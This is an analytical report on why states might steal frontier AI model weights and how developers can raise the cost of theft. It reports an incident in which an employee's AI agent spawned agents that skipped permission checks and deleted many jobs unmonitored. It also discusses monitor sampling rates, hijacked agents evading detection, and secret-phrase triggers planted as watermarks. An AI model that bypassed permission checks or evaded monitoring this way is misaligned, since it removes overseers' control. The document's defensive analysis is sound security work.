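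Requiring physical access remains a useful defence against attackers who use AI. If a machine has no network connection, an attacker still needs a person to reach it, and that person can be seen, searched and arrested. AI agents can help to choose an employee to bribe or deceive, but they cannot replace that employee.

Hardware limits on transfer speed do not depend on the attacker's skill either. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. Copying that much through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, however many AI agents the attacker used. This works only if the intruder cannot reprogram the device that enforces the limit and the data has no faster route out.

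A long cryptographic key also remains impractical to guess, however cheap labour becomes. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. But the key protects data only while the algorithm and the software around it are sound. Mythos Preview found flaws in widely used cryptography libraries, including one that let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. Thieves can also steal a key instead of guessing it. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that developers had left inside. Keys are safer in a chip that uses them without releasing them.

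With AI, legal risk makes up a larger share of the attacker's remaining costs. For the criminal in the table, the expected penalty rises from half of the total cost to ten-elevenths. Legal risk also grows with the number of attacks. If each attack carries an independent 1 percent chance of arrest, someone who carries out 40 has a 33 percent chance of being arrested at least once. Even if AI runs all 40 attacks at once, that person still faces the prison sentence. Legal risk does little to restrain criminals whose governments protect them, or the governments themselves.

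## What a state gains and pays by stealing an AI model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A government that steals them from an AI developer has little to fear from the police. Its decision depends mainly on how likely the theft is to succeed, what the weights are worth and what the operation costs, though exposure can also do it serious harm. These are the terms of the attack condition, pG > C + qF.

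A state can also get a capable model by training its own, learning from the outputs of somebody else's, hiring a developer's staff or stealing research ideas. If one of these methods gives it a nearly as capable model with less money or effort, stealing the weights may not be worthwhile.

### What the weights are worth

Training a model costs far more than running it. A RAND study of how to secure model weights (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that models process. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

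Training cost is a poor measure of G because a state's gain depends on how it can use the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since the developer could serve its customers more cheaply. Weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee sees more value in removing the model's safeguards, for example for surveillance or weapons development, and in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

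In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that until recently China had limited reasons to steal AI. That is changing because leading models now give an advantage in hacking, and a state that wanted to test Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model had no legal way to do so. But Lohn also describes China as competing to spread cheap, good-enough models rather than to build the most capable one. Its government distrusts foreign models, which may contain hidden triggers.

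A shortage of chips limits the gain too. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models but has too little computing power to deploy them as widely as the United States can. Just Security, an American online law journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. The shortage matters most for a state that wants to serve millions of users. An intelligence service that wants to run a few hundred copies of a model to search for software flaws needs far fewer chips.

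Weights also lose value as the thief's own models improve. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. Suppose a state would match a new model by itself after seven months, and that having it earlier is worth $100 million a month. Weights stolen on the day of release would be worth $700 million, but five months later they would be worth $200 million. A state that keeps its access can copy each new model as it appears, so the access may be worth much more than any one set of weights. A longer American lead would make theft more valuable. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

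### Five categories of attacker

RAND sorts attacks on AI developers into five categories of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist's attack |
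| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker's opportunistic attack |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | An attack by a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | A standard operation by a leading state |
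| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top priority of the most capable states |

Attackers in the top two categories, OC4 (standard operations) and OC5 (top-priority operations), also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get an OC5 budget. That budget would pay for 100 OC4 operations, so a state that spends it on one AI developer gives up a great deal of other spying. A defence that raised the cost of theft to $50 million would put the weights beyond the reach of an OC4 operation but well within reach of an OC5 one.

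### The cost of the next operation

Defenders often estimate the cost of an attack by adding up what each part would cost to buy or develop, such as $500,000 for a Chrome browser exploit. RAND warns that this method is misleading for states, which routinely develop such capabilities and use them many times. The marginal cost of another operation is therefore much lower than the cost of building everything from scratch.

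Suppose a state has already spent $100 million on exploits, servers and access to suppliers' networks, and attacking one more developer would cost another $3 million. If the state expects to gain $100 million from the theft, it expects a profit of $97 million from attacking, because the first $100 million is spent either way. A defender who counts the full $103 million will wrongly conclude that the attack isn't worthwhile for the state.

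The earlier spending still matters if the operation puts the tools at risk. If there is a 20 percent chance that the developer discovers the attack and exposes tools that would cost $50 million to replace, the expected loss is $10 million, and C rises from $3 million to $13 million. Defenders can therefore bring the attacker's marginal cost closer to the total cost by finding and publishing shared tools, and by making the attacker do work that is useful against only one target.

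### How likely the theft is to succeed

RAND found 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights and grouped them into nine categories. They include exploiting zero-days, stealing passwords, bribing employees, compromising suppliers, reading the signals that equipment gives off, and staging a military takeover. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere.

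RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from national security agencies, to estimate how feasible each route is for each category of attacker. The experts scored routes from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), commented on draft scores and then discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. The final scores are rough averages that exclude opinions contradicted by known attacks.

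These scores are not estimates of p, because they assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. A theft that takes four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, succeeds only 24 percent of the time. A state with three independent plans of that kind would still have a 56 percent chance that at least one works.

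The scores for states matter most here, but they are also the least certain. Experts agreed much more about criminals and amateurs than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, suppliers and break-ins. Eight routes are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers. RAND thinks its assessments may understate the threat, because many state operations never become public. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a strong consensus among security professionals polled at workshops that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The polls measured professional opinion, and the participants may have been unusually worried about AI.

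### What exposure would cost

The reaction to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives some idea of what a state caught stealing weights could expect. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US government publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, suggests considering export restrictions and sanctions against companies that do this. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* says that admitting to such copying would undermine China's claims of technological self-reliance. The penalty for stealing weights would probably be heavier, because breaking into a company is plainly illegal, while Lohn is unsure whether American law prohibits distillation.

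Losing access to later models may cost the state more than sanctions would. Banerjee thinks a thief might have only "one chance", because developers would strengthen their security after a theft, but also thinks security is hard enough for a thief to have many chances. Suppose a state expects to gain $300 million from a developer's later models, and the first theft has a 30 percent chance of ending its access. The expected loss is $90 million, more than the $80 million profit the state makes in the first example of the attack condition.

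A state can reduce this risk by keeping the stolen model to itself. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any public model it suspects is a copy. That would catch a thief who published the weights or sold access to them, but not one who used them only inside an intelligence service.

### Theft compared with the alternatives

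If the theft fails, the state can still use its best alternative. Let A be what that alternative is worth after its costs. The state gets A without attempting a theft, so a successful theft adds only G − A. The attack condition becomes

**p(G − A) > C + qF**

The state in the first example has a 10 percent chance of stealing a secret worth $1 billion. The attempt costs $20 million, and the expected penalty is zero. Suppose the secret is a set of model weights. In the second column below, the state can distil the model for $50 million, and the result is worth $800 million to it, so A is $750 million. In the third column, the developer has not released the model, and the state's best alternative is to train its own, which is worth $300 million after costs, so A is $300 million.

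| | No alternative | Distillation | Training its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the alternative (A) | $0 | $750 million | $300 million |
| What a successful theft adds (G − A) | $1 billion | $250 million | $700 million |
| Expected gain from trying | $100 million | $25 million | $70 million |
| Expected profit from trying | $80 million | $5 million | $50 million |

If the state can distil the model, raising the cost of theft to $25 million, rather than $100 million, is enough to deter the state. The developer may therefore be able to deter theft while its cost is still far below the full value of the weights.

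Closing off distillation would make the state more likely to attempt theft, another case of displacement, but would leave it much worse off overall. The state expects to gain $755 million if it can distill the model as well as attempt the theft, but only $80 million if it has no alternative to theft.

A state might not compare theft with distillation before it acts. If companies do the distilling and an intelligence service does the stealing, the service may attempt a theft that adds little beyond what distillation provides. For some purposes, distillation is also a poor substitute for theft. A military looking for weaknesses in the exact model its adversary uses would learn less from an imitation.

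### Distillation and how much it explains

Chinese companies already use distillation on a large scale, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly evaded regional restrictions by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies believe that distillation greatly shortened development and reduced its cost.

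Distillation completely bypasses the protection of weights. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the distiller never breaks into the developer's systems or sees inside the model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and an outside estimate that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $10 million, the same as the budget of one OC4 operation, but the distiller is far more certain to get something for the money.

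The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), quotes a US official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks distillation helps but is far from the main driver.

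CNAS argues that such companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not pay. Their heavy use of it is a good reason to think it is worth the money, but does not show that it explains most of China's progress. If distillation costs only millions of dollars, even a modest improvement would justify it. CNAS accepts that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

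Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a rough estimate, based on public models, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Tenfold is about the gap in computing power between some Chinese developers and the leading American ones. The evidence is patchy, and the reduction varies widely between tests. Some details of the agencies' advisory are also doubtful. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

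If the sceptics are right about distillation, the weights need more protection against theft. If the distilled model in the example were worth $400 million instead of $800 million, A would fall to $350 million and the expected profit from attempting theft would rise from $5 million to $45 million.

Blocking distillation may only briefly remove it as an alternative to stealing a model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary, and worst for independent companies without large data collections. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that the best open models are now strong enough to learn from, so developers depend less on Claude or GPT. However, outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps private, which is another reason unreleased weights are the most attractive to steal.

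### Stealing ideas and hiring people

A state can also steal the methods that developers use to make better models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights." They report that, between 2012 and 2023, these insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole a year's worth of insights could train an equally good model with about 35 percent of the computing power. This would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to the equivalent of about 3.5-fold, if the leader did not improve further.

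A state can use stolen weights immediately, but it needs chips, data and engineers to apply stolen ideas. If it has those resources, it can use an idea in every later model it trains. Ideas are also easier to steal, because an employee can remember a kilobyte of important research notes and repeat it at a party. Dean's forecast compares that kilobyte with two terabytes of weights, about two billion times as much data.

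Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes for stealing ideas, most of them taken from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The 20 experts they consulted rated some as feasible even for amateurs, including former employees who talk and passwords that companies leave exposed. The experts worried most about human intelligence, or spying through people. A developer that protects its weights well but lets its researchers discuss their work freely may therefore lead a state to steal ideas instead.

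Hiring researchers can be legal and gives the state people who know how to apply the ideas. Lohn reports that China has used rewards, such as its Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and coercion to bring researchers to the country. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. With the $20 million that the theft in the example costs, a state could pay 20 researchers $1 million each. But money may not be enough, because many Chinese AI researchers prefer to work in the United States. Epoch AI also doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, partly because leading companies learn from their rivals too.

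### Brundage's test

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that stealing a model's weights should cost much more than recreating them. This is an attractive test because a developer knows what its weights cost to make, but rarely what they are worth to a foreign government. Brundage compares this with nuclear weapons, which governments guard so well that a country is better off building its own than trying to steal one. He thinks developers can achieve the same for weights, because the files are large and hardly anyone needs direct access to them, but he is less hopeful about protecting ideas.

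The cost of stealing should include failed attempts, so the state in the example spends an average of $200 million per successful theft. The weights pass the test if recreating them would cost $50 million but fail if it would cost $1 billion. A developer that spends more on each new model therefore has to keep improving its security to keep passing. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than the Stuxnet operation, which he puts at about $1 billion. Once they do, a state could spend a full OC5 budget on theft and still save money if it succeeded at the first attempt.

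Recreating a model also becomes cheaper as methods improve. If the cost keeps halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to recreate today will cost about $350 million in a year. The test is therefore hardest to pass when the weights are new.

A model's weights can be worth stealing even when theft costs more than recreating them, if theft is faster. Suppose recreating a model costs $500 million and takes two years, while stealing it costs $800 million and takes one. If having the model is worth $50 million a month, getting it a year earlier is worth $600 million, twice the extra cost of theft. A state that cannot get enough chips to train the model has an even stronger reason to steal it.

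## How AI developers can raise the cost of theft

A developer can make its model weights harder to copy, though it can do little about how much a foreign government wants them. RAND's study of model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker category with the same number. SL3 should stop a criminal team with $1 million to spend, SL4 a state's standard operations, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

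### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said publicly that neither was fully at SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic replied that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

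That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating. An outsider may miss good defences and rate a company too low, or miss mistakes and rate it too high. But Anthropic concedes the main point in its own risk report of August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, the company designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine new zero-days. Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop such attackers.

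Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computing power at providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It adds that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

### What each measure costs a thief

The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, approval by two people and a ban on running unapproved programs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter versions of many of them. Each measure forces the thief to do something extra but also burdens the developer.

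| Measure | What the thief has to do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Get into one of a few well-guarded sites | Freedom to use any data centre with spare chips |
| Approval by two people | Recruit or deceive two employees | Speed, especially in an emergency |
| Narrow interfaces | Find a flaw in a small, closely checked program | Researchers' freedom to work on the weights directly |
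| Limits on outbound data | Stay hidden for days or weeks | Capacity to serve many users |
| Hardware-protected computing | Attack the chip itself | Years of waiting for suitable chips |
| Staff vetting | Recruit someone who has passed checks and will face more | Some applicants, and employees' privacy |
| Isolation from outside networks | Get a person or a device into the building | Easy use of outside software, data and services |

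Keeping fewer copies of the weights lowers p in the attack condition. If each site that holds the weights has an independent 2 percent chance of theft per year, a developer with 20 sites has a 33 percent chance of at least one theft in a year, while a developer with five has about a 10 percent chance. Reducing the number of accounts that can access the weights lowers p for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights.

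Two-person approval protects against bribery because a spy has to recruit two employees instead of one. Suppose that each employee a spy approaches has a 10 percent chance of agreeing and a 30 percent chance of reporting the approach, which ends the operation. A spy who keeps asking has a 25 percent chance of recruiting one accomplice but only about a 6 percent chance of recruiting two. This protection disappears if one administrator can switch off the approval system, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

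A narrow interface lets employees and programs use a model without letting them open the file that contains it. A developer can check a small interface far more thoroughly than a whole operating system. If one exploitable flaw remains in every 50,000 lines of code, an interface of 5,000 lines has about a 10 percent chance of containing one, while a system of five million lines contains about a hundred. AI makes flaws easier to find in both, but the developer has a realistic chance of finding any that remain in the small interface before attackers do.

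Hardware-protected computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that hardware protection could greatly reduce the number of ways an intruder can get in. Current chips do not fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the machine's main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand a physical attack. These designs also do not prevent an intruder from combining several permitted operations to extract data.

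Vetting makes recruitment slower and riskier for a spy, but a private company cannot investigate its staff as a government can. Some developers are hiring people with experience of this work, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Interviews and background checks don't protect against AI agents, which now have access to much of what employees can reach. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving or hijacked model as another kind of insider.

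### Slowing the copy

Model weights are large, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting the rate of outbound data. Two terabytes of weights take under six hours to transfer at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. Compression can shorten these times, so the developer has to set the limit low enough to allow for it.

The table shows how a slower connection affects the chance of detection, assuming the defender has an independent 10 percent chance each day of noticing the transfer. The last column shows how many answers the same connection could carry at once, assuming each answer needs about 400 bytes (roughly 100 tokens) a second.

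| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy two terabytes | Chance of noticing in time | Answers the model can send at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 2% | 250,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 22% | 25,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 91% | 2,500 |

A defence that would almost certainly miss a six-hour theft would probably catch one that took 23 days. If the defender interrupts the theft halfway, the thief also gains much less than they would from half a set of documents, because half a model is unlikely to work.

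The delay alone reduces the thief's gain only slightly. In the earlier example of a state that would catch up after seven months, having the model sooner is worth $100 million a month, so copying that takes 23 days lowers the gain from $700 million to about $625 million. The developer would need a limit of about 0.2 megabytes a second to halve the gain through delay alone. The limit is therefore useful mainly because it gives defenders time to notice the theft and stop it.

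The last column shows why developers do not simply choose the lowest limit. A company with millions of customers cannot send all its answers through a connection of one megabyte per second. The strictest limits suit a model that the developer keeps for its own research, which is the kind a state has most reason to steal. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area.

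The limit on outbound data also has to apply to all sites combined, because ten sites that each allow one megabyte a second allow ten in total. Guards have to control what people carry out, because an employee could leave with two terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

### Marking the weights

A watermark can help a developer prove that its model was stolen, though it cannot prevent the theft. The secret phrase that Banerjee proposed is a simple watermark. Suppose a developer trains its model to give particular replies to five secret phrases, and an unrelated model would give each reply one time in a hundred. The chance that an unrelated model would give all five is then one in ten billion. If the developer trains the copy at each site to respond to different phrases, it might also learn which site the stolen copy came from.

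Such marks could also help to distinguish theft from distillation. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers is unlikely to reproduce replies to phrases that its developer never sent. However, a thief can try to remove the marks with further training. The original developer may also have to reveal the phrases to convince a court or another government, and the thief can then train the model to ignore them. It therefore makes sense to keep some phrases in reserve.

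In the attack condition, a watermark raises q, but only for thieves who let outsiders use the stolen model.

### A standard for SL5

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public plan for stopping a state's top-priority operation. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical members include security engineers from AI companies. Security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though it does not necessarily represent their views.

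Version 0.1, dated March 2026, adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the models. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and researchers cannot type in new code as they go. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any data too large for the enclave's outbound limit must leave on encrypted drives.

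Many of the physical requirements come from the rules for American intelligence facilities. Two people with the highest level of vetting must always be present in the protected area. Shielded cabinets must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, because equipment can give off signals that reveal what it is processing. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in an approved container, and the barriers have to hold until the guards arrive.

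The draft sets five levels of vetting for staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people in the two highest levels also go through interviews. The rules get stricter as access increases, from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to reporting foreign contacts, announcing travel and accepting restrictions after leaving the company.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. A chip maker has to include security features before it finalises a design, so a developer that asks for them later must wait for the next generation of chips.

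This timetable may be too slow. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A developer that reaches SL5 in 2029 could have spent a year protecting such a model with weaker security. States also have reason to steal today's models, which can already find zero-days.

### Why developers hold back

Better security takes people away from other work. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the work took three months, the engineers alone cost about $19 million, nearly twice the budget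 of a state's standard operation. The product delays may have cost more than the engineers.

Stricter measures would slow research permanently. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that developers would need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more closely and restrict what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Mehta adds that these steps could slow model development. Under the SL5 draft, a researcher with a new way to study a model's inner workings would have to get the code tested and signed before running it on the weights, which would slow safety research as well as product development.

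Existing data centers are another obstacle. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Edouard Harris, a co-author of the report it describes, warning in 2025 that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. A developer that has spent billions on such a site has a strong reason to accept weaker security.

Competition makes strong security more expensive for a developer. Suppose that strong security delays the developer's next model by a month and costs it $1 billion in sales, of which $800 million goes to rivals, but also lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the rest of the country $10 billion.

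| | Developer acts alone | All developers act together |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Benefit to the developer | $400 million | $400 million |
| Developer's net result | −$600 million | +$200 million |
| Benefit to the rest of the country | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A developer that acts alone loses $600 million, even though the country gains. This is partly because some losses fall on other people, which is also why other companies underinvest in security. But the table also shows that a developer that counts only its own profits may prefer a rule that also makes its rivals delay to the present situation, because customers could no longer leave for a rival that skipped the delay. The rule works less well if many customers would go to foreign companies that do not have to follow it.

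An American lead in AI is worth less if China can copy each new model. Some people in the industry argue that any slowdown would let China catch up, a view Harris called "an illusion" in The Washington Times (2024). Delaying a model by one month for security strengthens the American position if it prevents a theft that would have given China the model six months early, but it loses a month of progress if nobody would have stolen the model.

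### Requirements and classified help

The example of the competing developers is a good argument for public requirements. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that developers could do much more and should "be required to". OpenAI has accepted the principle in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which proposes that governments require developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. The proposal leaves open how strict the requirements should be, which would determine most of their cost.

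Governments also have classified threat assessments and specialist expertise that developers cannot buy, and Rosen wants them to share both. A developer that knows which suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised can focus its security budget on those suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues add that government cooperation might give companies access to stronger network encryption and trusted chip factories. They also doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5.

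However, their draft gives reasons for caution. It requires developers to screen all outside data for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, but says that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state. If nobody can, large transfers would have to go by courier, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. A law that adopted the draft now could force companies to pay for measures that do not work, or prohibit useful ones unnecessarily.

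Strict rules could also favour the largest companies, which can spread the cost of a shielded building over more customers. Vetting that discourages foreign applicants could push researchers and their ideas to other countries. Government involvement does not guarantee safety either. The Jerusalem Post cites a *New York Times* report that hackers linked to China are suspected of using an AI tool to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

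These objections apply much more to some measures than to others. Governments could reasonably now require limits on outbound data, fewer accounts with access to weights and two-person approval, because developers already use versions of these measures and they also help against criminals. Governments could also require independent assessments with access to internal systems, which would answer Anthropic's complaint about RAND's rating. On the day the *Financial Times* article appeared, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called for similar access for evaluators of models and safety measures. Decisions about buildings and chips are harder, because waiting for better evidence may make it impossible to reach SL5 by 2029. Paying chip makers to include security features that developers may never need could be worthwhile insurance, but a ban on training across several sites can wait.

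### Detecting, delaying and punishing a thief

Detection works largely the same way for weights as for other secrets, and Anthropic's disclosures show how much it still needs to improve. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, then unreleased. They could use the model for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors never reached the weights, but in two weeks a thief could copy a two-terabyte file of weights about 60 times at 100 megabytes a second, or about 60 percent of it at one megabyte a second.

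In another case, an employee's AI agent started other agents that skipped permission checks on a cluster with very sensitive resources. No automated monitoring covered them, and Anthropic noticed only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A spy who hijacked such an agent would have avoided deleting anything, so Anthropic might not have noticed.

Even where Anthropic monitors its AI systems, it checks only 0.2 percent of some kinds of internal traffic. If it picks requests at random, it has a 2 percent chance of checking at least one request from a hijacked agent that makes ten, and an 86 percent chance if the agent makes 1,000. The monitor must then detect that something is wrong. Light sampling can therefore expose a long operation but will rarely catch a short one, which is another reason to slow the thief down.

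Decoys could help too. A developer might store a file that looks like the weights of an unreleased model but contains worthless numbers, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens it. A thief who mistook it for the real file and copied it over a slow connection would also waste weeks.

A reset can interrupt a slow transfer or evict a thief who is waiting to copy the next model, but it cannot undo a copy already made.

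Deterrence by denial works only if the attacker knows something about the defence. Anthropic published its list of ten controls but removed its caveats about six of them from the public version. A foreign intelligence service can therefore learn what it would have to get past, but not where the controls are weak. Anthropic also states in the document that the protections were not designed to stop such a service, so any deterrent effect is probably larger on criminals than on states.

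A developer cannot deter a state by threatening to punish it, because only governments can impose sanctions, bring charges or retaliate. But it can make punishment more likely by giving investigators evidence, such as watermarks and records of who opened the model weights. It has to keep those records for more than a year, because a spy may go unnoticed for that long.
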